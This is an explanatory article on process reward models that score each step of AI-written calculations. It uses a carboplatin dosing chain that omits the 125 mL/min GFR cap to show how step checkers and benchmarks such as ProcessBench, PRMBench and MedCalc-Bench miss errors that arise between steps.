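# Step-by-step checking of AI calculations in drug dosing, structural design and flight planning

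## What a step checker does and where errors between steps arise

A step checker, or process reward model (PRM), is a machine-learning model that scores each intermediate step of a calculation written by another model. Language models solve multi-step problems by writing out their working line by line, and a complete worked solution, from question to answer, is called a chain. Researchers first built step checkers for mathematics problems, where a wrong line loses a mark. The same kind of chain can produce the dose of a cancer drug, the dimensions of a beam or the fuel load of an aircraft. Somebody has to certify these results, which means vouching that they are safe to act on for a stated use, based on evidence an accountable body accepts. Step scores seem a natural basis for certification, but their value depends largely on which errors show up in a step at all.

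### A carboplatin dose with one line missing

Carboplatin is a chemotherapy drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, so the right dose depends on how fast the kidneys filter blood (the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, in mL/min). Suppose a model must calculate the dose for a 30-year-old man who weighs 100 kg. His serum creatinine, the blood level of a waste product that the kidneys clear, is 0.6 mg/dL. His doctor wants a drug exposure of AUC 5, where AUC is the area under the curve of drug concentration against time.

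The usual first step is the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates creatinine clearance from age, weight and serum creatinine. (*Association Between Body Mass Index and Hematotoxicity in Gynecological Cancer Patients* has it written out with the extra factor of 0.85 for women.)

clearance = (140 − 30) × 100 / (72 × 0.6) = 255 mL/min

The second step is Calvert's formula, which appears in US drug labels such as Accord Healthcare's *CARBOplatin Injection, USP* (2025) as target AUC × (GFR + 25):

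dose = 5 × (255 + 25) = about 1,400 mg

Both lines are arithmetically correct, but the dose is nearly double what it should be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises doctors to cap the estimated GFR in the formula at 125 mL/min, whichever equation produced the estimate, as CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, explained in January 2011. With that cap, the dose is 5 × (125 + 25) = 750 mg.

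If the man's kidneys really filter 125 mL/min, 1,400 mg would give him an AUC of about 9.3 instead of 5. For previously treated patients, the label lists severe platelet loss in 16% at an AUC of 4 to 5 and 33% at 6 to 7, with no figures for higher AUCs. There is no known antidote to an overdose. The capped dose also fits what doctors would prescribe if they had a measured GFR. In *Accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimates among patients with cancer*, the median AUC 5 dose for patients with a measured GFR of 120 or more was 750 mg.

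The cap exists because laboratories changed how they measure creatinine. The newer, standardized method tends to give lower values in people with normal kidneys, which raises their estimated GFR and therefore their dose. Goldberg (2010), in *IOM Review Of Duke Genomics Trials To Focus On Validation, Scientific Criteria*, reported that the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) wrote twice in October 2010 to the groups running its trials, 98 of which needed new dosing instructions. For patients with abnormally low creatinine, the second letter gave two options: calculate with a creatinine of at least 0.6 mg/dL, or cap the estimated GFR at 125. The man in the example has a creatinine of exactly 0.6, so the first option would not change his 1,400 mg dose. A separate instruction in the same letter limits his dose by setting a maximum, for each target AUC, on every dose based on an estimated GFR.

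The cap applies only to estimated GFR. The NCI considered the label's instructions safe as written when doctors measure GFR directly, and the FDA agreed, according to a headline in The Cancer Letter's *New Creatinine Test Raises Questions About Accuracy Of Carboplatin Dosing* (2010). The dosing section of the 2025 label still contains Calvert's formula without a cap, so a pharmacist who compared the chain with that section line by line would find no error in the chain.

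### Errors within a step and errors between steps

An error within a step is visible in that step alone. If the model had written 225 instead of 255, anyone with a calculator could find the error without looking at another line. An error between steps lies in how the steps connect or in what they leave out. The carboplatin dose can go wrong between steps in at least five ways.

The error in the example above is an omission, because no line applies the cap. Trained checkers do miss such errors. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, includes some of the wrong solutions that its checker accepted. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags, each holding one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags match again. The solution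 counts five favourable outcomes out of thirty, one per colour, which looks reasonable but leaves out a factor of two. Bob now holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and returning either one makes the bags match, so there are ten favourable outcomes.

A unit can change between steps. Accord Healthcare's label has a note in bold that Calvert's formula gives the dose in milligrams, not milligrams per square metre of body surface. The two are easy to confuse because other doses on the same label are per square metre. Someone who read a result of 750 mg as 750 mg/m² would prepare 1,650 mg for a man with a body surface of 2.2 m².

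Assumptions can change while the symbols stay the same. Calvert and colleagues derived their formula in 1989 from 31 patients whose GFR they had measured with a radioactive tracer. Few hospitals have that measurement available, so doctors substitute the Cockcroft–Gault estimate, which often leads to too high a dose, according to *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity*, a 2026 review. Creatinine values have changed too. The older assay that Cockcroft and Gault used gave results roughly 0.1 to 0.3 mg/dL higher than current ones, according to *Adjustment of creatinine clearance for carboplatin dosing in Calvert's formula*. Adding 0.2 mg/dL to the young man's creatinine, a correction that some in Japan have suggested, lowers his clearance to 191 mL/min and his uncapped dose to about 1,080 mg. This shows how much an unnoticed change of assay can affect a dose, but it isn't dosing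 guidance, since the NCI told its investigators to drop all such corrections as inadequately validated.

The model can carry a wrong value forward. For example, it might write "estimated GFR exceeds 125, so use 125" and then calculate 5 × (255 + 25), multiplying correctly but using 255 instead of 125.

Finally, an AI can apply a formula outside the range of the data behind it. Cockcroft and Gault derived theirs from 236 men with measured clearances between 30 and 130 mL/min, according to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies*. A result of 255 mL/min is almost twice the top of that range, and the formula includes no check for this.

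These categories overlap. The two-line 1,400 mg chain omits a step, uses an estimated quantity in place of a measured one, and applies its first formula outside its valid range. The cap is a crude fix for the last two problems. Such problems also arise outside constructed examples. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes an elderly, obese patient with bladder cancer and little muscle, whose Cockcroft–Gault dose was 46.1% higher than the dose based on measured GFR.

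### How steps become scores

Developers can train a checker with feedback on only the final answer, called outcome supervision, or on each step, called process supervision. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision produced a considerably more reliable checker for competition mathematics.

Outcome supervision is known to give full credit to a chain that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. This would happen often in dosing. For example, a 70-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL has an estimated clearance of 68 mL/min and an AUC 5 dose of 465 mg, whether or not the chain includes a line for the cap. Under outcome supervision, a thousand cases like his would not teach a model to include that line. Process supervision can fix this, but only if the person judging the steps notices the missing line and marks down one of the lines that are present.

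A step checker is not always trained with process supervision. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained one from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain is correct if and only if every one of its steps is. They also point out that some other checkers score a step by estimating how often continuations from that point reach the right answer. Such a score is better evidence of whether the chain will succeed than of whether the step is true.

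A checker takes as input the text of the question, followed by the steps in order, and outputs one number after each step. Lightman and colleagues define this number as the probability that the step is correct, while Jia and colleagues define it as the probability that the chain up to that point contains an error. Jia and colleagues count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what comes before it.

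Under that definition, a checker has a fair chance of catching some errors between steps. Its input includes all the earlier lines, so it can detect the contradiction when a chain arrives at 125 and then calculates with 255. The missing cap is harder to catch, because the line 5 × (255 + 25) does follow from the line above it and from Calvert's formula as printed. The chain never states that estimates above 125 do not belong in that formula, so a checker could give the line a low score only if it had learned that rule in training.

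To compare whole chains, developers reduce the step scores to a single number. Lightman and colleagues defined the score of a solution as the probability that every step is correct, and calculated it as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the score of step i. (This is exact if each pᵢ is the probability that step i is right given that all earlier steps were.) The alternative is the minimum, which takes the weakest step as the score of the chain. Over twenty steps at 0.99 each, the product is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and the minimum is 0.99. For choosing among many solutions this hardly mattered: the checker picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. As a statement about one particular chain it matters a lot, because the first number implies a risk of nearly one in five and the second suggests one in a hundred.

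An omitted step contributes no factor to either number. Suppose the model writes the carboplatin calculation in three lines (clearance, adding 25, multiplying by 5), while a complete version has a fourth line for the cap. Suppose also that a checker that doesn't know about the cap gives every line 0.99.

| | Three lines, no cap | Four lines, with cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | about 1,400 mg | 750 mg |
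| Product of step scores | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| Minimum step score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dangerous chain scores slightly higher on the product and the same on the minimum. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. This is a nuisance in mathematics, but when the additional step applies a safety limit, the bias favors the solution that omits it.

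### Measuring what a checker catches

Error recall is the share of erroneous steps that a checker flags. A false alarm is a flag on a correct step, or on a chain that contains no error. Neither recall nor the false alarm rate is very informative alone, since a checker that flags every step has perfect recall.

If 100 of 1,000 dose calculations each contain one wrong step, a checker with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 900 correct calculations, it flags another 90, so half of all flags are mistaken and staff may start to ignore flags. Of the 820 unflagged calculations, 10 are wrong, or one in 82. This last figure matters most to someone who has to act on an unflagged dose, and it depends on the original model's error rate as well as on the checker.

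False alarms are more likely in longer chains. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of correct twenty-step chains.

Recall can also fail to count omissions. Its denominator is the number of erroneous steps, which includes a missing step only if the test's builders assigned the fault to a line that is present. A checker could score 100% on a test containing only visible errors and still pass every chain that leaves out a cap.

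Many tests cover only the first error in a chain of steps. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling there, and Jia and colleagues explain that later steps inherit the mistake, so it is no longer clear what it would mean for one of them to be correct. Stopping at the first error is sensible for raising an alarm, but it means the test can't measure whether a checker finds a second, unrelated error further down the chain. Graders can also disagree about where the first error is. In the carboplatin chain, one might choose the line that puts 255 into Calvert's formula, and another the line before it, which used Cockcroft–Gault outside its range.

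Recall also depends heavily on whether the checker has a reference solution, a known correct derivation to compare with. Anyone who can compare the 1,400 mg calculation with the 750 mg one will spot the fault in seconds. Test designers usually have a reference solution, but a hospital usually doesn't, because if it had one it wouldn't need the model's calculation. Recall measured with a reference is therefore weak evidence of recall without one.

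### Ranking, training and vouching

Developers mostly use step checkers to rank candidate answers. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so ranking helps whenever a good candidate scores above the bad ones. If all 1,860 carboplatin calculations leave out the cap, the one the checker selects will still be an overdose. Even in mathematics, the top-ranked solution had a wrong final answer for more than a fifth of the problems.

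A second use is training, where each step's score becomes a reward for training the next version of the model. Occasional wrong scores are tolerable if they average out, but systematic ones are more worrying because the model may learn to make the errors the checker misses. Lightman and colleagues mention this use but deliberately did not try it, and they warn that the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model.

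Certifying a single answer is different from both, because there is one patient and one chain of steps, with no other candidates to compare and no thousands of examples to average over. The score must be calibrated, so that chains scored at 0.99 are wrong about one time in a hundred, and someone must know how often the checker misses each kind of error in this type of calculation. Ranking requires neither. Lightman and colleagues observed that their large checker was slightly biased towards judging steps correct. When they used it to label data, they counted a step as wrong if its probability of being wrong exceeded 20%, a threshold they call arbitrary. A uniform bias of that sort does not harm a ranking. In a hospital, the threshold would determine who receives which dose, and it would have to meet whatever legal and professional standards apply.

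Ireland's health service already uses a simpler safeguard for the carboplatin cap. Its cancer-drug ordering software includes the 125 mL/min limit in the standard formula, according to HSE's *CARBOplatin Dosing Formulae available in NCIS Med* (2022). The health service also renamed the input, so "GFR" now refers only to a measured rate and a Cockcroft–Gault value is labelled "eCrCl", for estimated creatinine clearance. This is a deterministic check, fixed code that gives the same result for the same input. It addresses one omission and one changed assumption, both of which people had found years earlier.

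## Step checkers trained on mathematics

A trained checker, unlike the fixed rule in Ireland's ordering software, might also catch errors that nobody anticipated. Most evidence on whether it does comes from mathematics, where a program can mark final answers. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, lists only two open-source checkers trained exclusively on reasoning outside mathematics.

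### Process against outcome supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Annotators saw each problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and were asked to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step qualified if it contained false information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The second condition covers some omissions. For example, the line 5 × (255 + 25) contains no false arithmetic, but nobody could reach the correct answer of 750 mg without undoing it, so an annotator who could see the right calculation would have reason to mark it.

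The resulting dataset had only 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. Uesato and colleagues then used each checker's scores to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The checker trained on final answers led to a wrong answer on 14.8% of problems, and the one trained on steps on 14.1%. Human raters also read chosen solutions that had the right answer. They found a wrong step in 4.4% of those chosen with the answer-trained checker and 3.5% of those chosen with the step-trained one, but they disagreed too often for that difference to mean much. Counting every error that either rater saw gives 8.3% and 6.5%, and counting only errors that both saw gives about 0.5% for each checker.

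The kind of supervision mattered more for the model that writes the solutions. One version learned from final answers alone, and another learned from complete human-written solutions. Without a checker, they got the final answer wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of those from the first version contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the second. These figures are noisy too, but someone who checked only final answers would have thought the two versions about equally good.

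OpenAI repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems and far more labels. Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems, and published their training data as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one method.

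Most of the solutions that reached the labellers had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of the checker. These were useful examples because each contained at least one error that the checker had missed. The drawback is that the data included few solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. For example, a chain that overlooks the cap still reaches the right answer for a patient whose clearance is 68 mL/min.

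The main test was best-of-N, in which the checker picks one of N solutions to a problem and a program marks that solution's final answer. On 500 held-out problems, the step-trained checker scored 78.2%, while a checker trained on final answers did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no checker. On 234 problems from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the step-trained checker scored 72.9%, the answer-trained checker 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the answer-trained checker did worse than majority voting.

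Lightman and colleagues think DeepMind saw so little difference between process and outcome supervision because of the amount of data. In their view, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision gains an advantage as the data grow. To compare the two fairly, they trained small checkers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Process supervision did better at every data size, although the step labels in this experiment came from their large checker rather than from people.

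Best-of-N measures ranking, and only by final answers. A checker that prefers a right answer with faulty working loses nothing on this test.

### What labels up to the first error leave out

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI stopped labelling at the first incorrect step to keep labelling costs low and to simplify the comparison between outcome and process supervision. Both then show that a wrong solution contains an error, and process supervision adds only the error's location. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind stopped at the same point, but the researchers then labelled every later step incorrect, whereas OpenAI left those steps unlabelled.

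Suppose a carboplatin chain starts with a clearance of 225 instead of 255 and ends by giving the dose in mg/m² instead of mg. DeepMind's rule labels every line after the first error incorrect, so the last line would get the same label even if its unit were right. OpenAI's rule gives the last line no label. Neither rule's labels distinguish a line that only inherits a wrong value from one that adds another mistake, so the checker can't learn the difference. It might still detect the wrong unit because of other chains in which the unit was the first error, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so after an earlier error. A user can work around this by correcting the first error and running the checker again, provided somebody knows the correction.

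Such a checker also can't learn what a repair looks like. A model might write 1,400 mg, notice in the next line that the estimated clearance exceeds 125, and recalculate 750 mg. The final dose is fine, but with the product or the minimum of the step scores, one low score keeps the whole chain low. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this with two probabilities per step. The break probability aₜ is the chance that step t makes a valid chain invalid, and the repair probability bₜ is the chance that it makes an invalid chain valid again. The probability vₜ that the chain is valid after step t is then

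vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − aₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × bₜ

If the 1,400 mg line has a break probability of 0.9, validity falls from 1 to 0.1. If the correcting line has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, validity rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. Without the repair term, it would fall to 0.095.

Gan and colleagues wanted to test whether the learned probabilities track real repairs. They found few public examples of steps after an error, so they had an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade) label about 10,000 pairs of steps. Their evidence on repairs therefore depends on another model's labels.

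### Labels without human labellers

Human labels are expensive, and hardly anyone has matched PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a second language model that finishes solutions. It starts from a given step, writes N different continuations to the end, and a program counts how many reach the known right answer. This gives two possible labels:

soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / N

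hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues trained their checker on hard labels with N = 8. Both labels measure whether the right answer is still within reach, not whether the step is true. For the hard label, the chance of a "good" verdict depends only on N and on how often a single continuation succeeds:

| Chance that one continuation reaches the right answer | "Good" label with N = 4 | "Good" label with N = 8 |
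|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

With eight continuations per step (N = 8), a wrong step gets a good label more often than not if one continuation in ten happens to recover. When a problem is so hard that only one continuation in twenty succeeds from a sound step, that step gets a bad label two times out of three.

Labels based on continuations could be wrong in both directions for dosing calculations. For the 70-year-old with a clearance of 68 mL/min, a model could write the false line "no upper limit applies to an estimated clearance". The error doesn't affect this patient's dose, so every competent continuation would still reach 465 mg and the line would get a perfect label. For the 30-year-old, "estimated clearance = 255 mL/min" is correct arithmetic, but if the model that writes the continuations doesn't apply the cap, none of them reaches the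 correct dose of 750 mg and the line gets a zero.

Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K. Agreement peaked at 86% with four continuations per step and declined with more, which they attribute to false positives. The table above shows why this would happen. One wrong label in seven, on school problems, would be alarming in a dosing record, but the errors did little harm to ranking. On MATH, their checker chose better among candidate solutions than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to their dataset, which was four times as large and built from solutions by the same kind of model that the checker would later judge.

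A newer labelling method scores each step by how far it moves a model towards the correct answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a checker trained this way located errors better than one trained on sampled continuations. The method still needs the correct answer to every training problem. Labelling dose calculations this way would first require thousands of correct doses, with the dose cap applied.

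### Finding the first error: ProcessBench

Best-of-N can't show how many errors a checker finds. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a test from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured this directly on 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, from school problems to Olympiad level. The checker must name the earliest wrong step or declare that all steps are correct. Its score is

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

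where E is the share of faulty solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and C is the share of correct solutions it accepts. (F1 more commonly combines precision and recall.) This harmonic mean punishes one-sided checkers. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted as an LLM judge, accepted 94.1% of correct solutions on one Olympiad-level set but located only 31.0% of the errors, so it gets 46.7 instead of the plain average of 62.6. A checker that accepts everything gets zero.

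Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training supplied the labels. At first they worked without reference solutions, but they hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them the references, which the checkers did not get. A solution was kept only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on its label. Even with the references, about 30% of solutions failed this test and were dropped.

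In the same test, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the correct final answer, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but the error rate rose sharply with difficulty. On school problems a right answer is good evidence of right steps, which probably helps explain why outcome supervision did so well at DeepMind. On Omni-MATH it is weak evidence, so labels from sampled continuations are less reliable there.

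Math-Shepherd's checker averaged 31.5 over the four sets, and the best existing open-source checker averaged 42.1. A checker that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5. General models prompted as judges scored higher. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 87.9.

Even 87.9 leaves a lot of errors. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located 74.8% of first errors and accepted 91.7% of correct solutions. If 100 of 1,000 calculations were wrong and it performed equally well on them, it would flag about 75 of the wrong ones and 75 of the correct ones. About one in 34 of the unflagged calculations would be wrong. (This is slightly too harsh, because ProcessBench counts a flag on the wrong step as a miss, although such a flag would still raise the alarm.)

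ProcessBench's annotators were instructed to count missing conditions, constraints and justifications as errors. But they recorded only where an error was, not what kind it was, so nobody can calculate from their labels how many omissions a checker finds.

### Nine error types: PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by type in *PRMBench*. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular fault, which produced 6,216 cases with every step labelled, including those after the first error. Eight of the nine categories contain faults, and the ninth contains only correct solutions. The scores combine performance on correct and wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50.

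| Fault in the solution | Average of 14 open-source checkers | Best of them (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B) | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Contradicts established facts | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Contradicts another step | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
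| Missing condition or prerequisite | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| None (several correct solutions) | 95.3 | 99.4 | 96.2 |

Overall, humans scored 83.8. The best models at release, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 and o1-mini, both scored 68.8, though Song and colleagues ran o1-mini on only 394 cases to save money.

Redundancy and circularity waste time but don't necessarily make an answer wrong. Of the other six faults, missing conditions were the hardest to detect for both the average open-source checker and the best one. On these, the average checker did barely better than guessing, and the best trailed humans by 21 points. This is the best evidence from mathematics that omissions are harder to catch than visible errors. However, GPT-4o created these omissions, and they may differ from the ones models make by themselves. Reviewers examined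 a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

Many checkers do badly because they accept nearly every step. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of wrong ones. The Gemini model that tied for first place accepted 89.0% of correct steps and flagged 49.8% of wrong ones.

Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 results and found practically no correlation (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). Math-Shepherd's checker had one of the worst PRMBench scores, 47.0, yet the solutions it selected were right 74.3% of the time on two mathematical test sets. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was much better at finding errors, with a PRMBench score of 65.5, but the solutions it selected were right 73.4% of the time. The best-of-N gains a developer advertises are therefore very weak evidence that a checker can reliably verify a single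 calculation.

### Scores in 2026

Specialised checkers have not advanced steadily on ProcessBench since then. Gan and colleagues reported 65.8 in September 2026 for their checker with break and repair probabilities. That is respectable for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth of PRM800K's labelled solutions, though the score drops to 58.3 without the additional final-answer labels. But *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already listed 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Gan and colleagues' checker still beat that model at guiding a search for solutions and at training another model, so here too the checker with the higher error-finding score was less useful for other tasks.

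The other gain of 2026 is lower cost. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a checker trained without step labels that beats an LLM judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. The paper also confirms that finding errors is generally harder than recognising correct solutions.

All of these figures are well below o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. General models have improved greatly since then, so a current one used as a judge would probably score even higher. But ProcessBench has been public since 2024, so a newer model's high score could partly reflect training on its problems.

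The choice of threshold complicates all such comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) followed Zheng and colleagues in picking the threshold for each model that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. This is reasonable when labelled examples are available, but a hospital would have to set its threshold before it knew which doses were wrong. The choice can matter a lot. She and colleagues found that one checker scored 8.2 points lower on PRMBench with a fixed threshold of 0.5 than with its best threshold.

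### A skipped prime number

She and her colleagues include a case that closely resembles the missing cap. In the problem, an emirp is defined as an integer that forms a prime when its digits are reversed, and the task is to find the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The first four two-digit primes are 11, 13, 17 and 19. Reversing the first three gives 11, 31 and 71, which are all prime, but reversing 19 gives 91, which is 7 × 13, so the answer is 19.

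Step 7 of the model's solution correctly identifies 19 as prime but never reverses it. Step 8 reverses 23 to 32, which is not prime, and correctly concludes that 23 is not an emirp. The solution then gives 23 as the answer because it omits the reversal of 19, which would have ruled 23 out.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored step 8 at 0.99, and the checker that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored it at 0.86. Both scores would pass the strict 20% threshold that Lightman and colleagues used for labelling.

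R-PRM, the checker that She and colleagues built, scored the step at 0.05. Most step checkers output a number directly, but R-PRM first writes an analysis covering what the earlier steps did, where the current step gets its data, whether it is consistent with what came before, and whether the calculation is right. It then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. Its score is the average probability of "yes" over separate analyses, ten by default. According to She and colleagues, its analysis in this case identified that the task required testing the primes in ascending order, rechecked 19 and found the discrepancy.

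The mechanism is plausible. A written analysis gives the checker room to ask what should have come between two steps, which a single number does not. And the comparison with the PRM800K checker is a fairly clean one, since R-PRM builds on the same human labels and the same base model. But the case is one that She and colleagues selected to illustrate their method. It proves that two strong checkers can give high scores to a step that follows an omission, and that a checker which reasons in text can catch one. It can't show how often either happens. For that, their results on whole test sets are more informative:

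| | Checker trained on PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | R-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the step after the skipped 19 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| PRMBench, missing conditions | 52.9 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| OlympiadBench, first errors located | 35.7% | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| OlympiadBench, correct solutions accepted | 87.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |

R-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B differ by 0.94 on one step but by only 3.6 points on missing conditions in general, where R-PRM is about 20 points behind humans. R-PRM also rejects nearly a third of correct Olympiad-level solutions, more than twice as many as the Qwen checker. Some of its success with omissions may therefore come from rejecting steps more readily. A simple control, which She and colleagues don't report, would be to add the missing line about 19 and its correct conclusion and see whether R-PRM's score rises.

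The case also does not prove that the other two checkers are particularly bad at catching omissions. In a second example from the same paper, a solution simplifies the cube root of (12t)² to 12t^(2/3), without applying the root to the 12. That error is visible in a single line, but the two checkers still gave the line 0.94 and 0.87, while R-PRM gave it 0.30.

To create training examples, She and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write analyses of PRM800K steps and kept those whose yes or no matched the human label. They later trained R-PRM to prefer analyses with the right verdict. Nobody checked the reasoning behind the verdicts, so the checker's own reasoning had only outcome supervision, with the weakness that process supervision was supposed to fix. The paper's excerpts from the emirp analysis include the objection that the solution didn't check all the smaller primes, but not the decisive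 fact that 91 is 7 × 13.

In the emirp problem, R-PRM could infer the missing line from the question, because the word "smallest" implies that every smaller prime needs testing. The carboplatin problem is harder in this respect, because nothing in the request for a dose indicates the cap. Neither ProcessBench nor PRMBench tests checkers on clinical rules of that kind.

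## Medical calculations graded stage by stage

MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024 by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools, tests AI models on calculations that involve clinical rules. It was not designed to test the checkers that grade those calculations. Each of its 1,047 test cases pairs a patient note, usually from a published case report, with a question such as what the patient's creatinine clearance is. The questions cover 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website where doctors look up formulas and risk scores. Some calculators are equations, such as Cockcroft–Gault, and others are scoring rules that add up points for findings such as recent surgery. The original grading covers only the final number and accepts anything within 5% of the reference answer.

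### Four grades instead of one

A 5% margin can hide a wrong formula. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, describe a 57-year-old man with a measured sodium of 127 mmol/L and a very high blood glucose of 527 mg/dL. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of Math-Shepherd.) High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so doctors correct for it. The equation named in the question gives

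corrected sodium = 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model instead wrote 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, using the wrong coefficient and failing to subtract 100. Its arithmetic is right and its result is within 5% of the reference, so the original grading counts it as correct. Whether 5% is a sensible tolerance depends on the quantity. For sodium, the accepted range runs from 130.4 to 144.1, which is wider than the normal range (135 to 145). For a carboplatin dose of 750 mg, the margin is 37.5 mg either way, far less than the error from a missing cap.

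Wang and colleagues regraded the benchmark in four stages, with a general model from DeepSeek as LLM judge:

| Stage | What has to be right | What the judge compares it with | Would a hospital have this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The equation or scoring rule | A library of reference formulas for the 55 calculators | Partly |
| Extracted values | Every number and category taken from the note | Annotated values for that patient | No |
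| Arithmetic | Each calculation as written | Nothing | Not needed |
| Final answer | The result, after any unit conversion | The reference answer | No |

A chain passes only if all four stages pass. Under this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer systems do much better, but the gap shows how much a grade can depend on what the grader checks.

The fall has more than one cause, however, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance, to as little as ±0.005 for an answer with two decimal places. The instructions they published for the judge are looser and allow "reasonable computational deviations" in the final answer. Some of the chains that lost their pass may have contained a wrong step and others may only have been imprecise, but the two totals don't show how many were of each kind.

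### How well the judge agreed with experts

Two medically trained experts and two students from related fields graded 46 of the same answers, which covered five calculators. The table gives the percentage of verdicts on which each pair agreed.

| | Formula | Extracted values | Arithmetic | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts with each other | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| LLM judge with experts | 90.2 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 97.8 |
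| Students with experts | 72.3 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 91.3 |

The experts disagreed about the formula in 7 of 46 answers, although they had the reference explanation. The judge agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other on formulas and final answers, but less often on extracted values. These differences are small. One answer is about two percentage points, so the difference on formulas is two or three answers.

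Agreement is also a weaker measure than error recall, which can be measured with ProcessBench and PRMBench. If most of the 46 answers were right at a given stage, a judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts on most of them. The percentages also don't separate missed errors from false alarms, and in drug dosing that distinction matters more than the overall agreement rate.

The judge was worse at identifying the type of error than at finding errors. The students agreed with the experts more than the judge did on all six error types that Wang and colleagues compared. For arithmetic errors, for example, agreement with the experts was 95.7% for the students and 73.9% for the judge.

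### Grading without a reference

Arithmetic is the only stage that the judge grades without a reference, as a checker in a hospital would have to do at every stage. For this stage, the judge is instructed to ignore whether the formula is appropriate and whether the input values are correct. It should therefore pass 5 × (255 + 25) = 1,400 even if the formula or the inputs are wrong. Without references, the method checks only for errors within a step.

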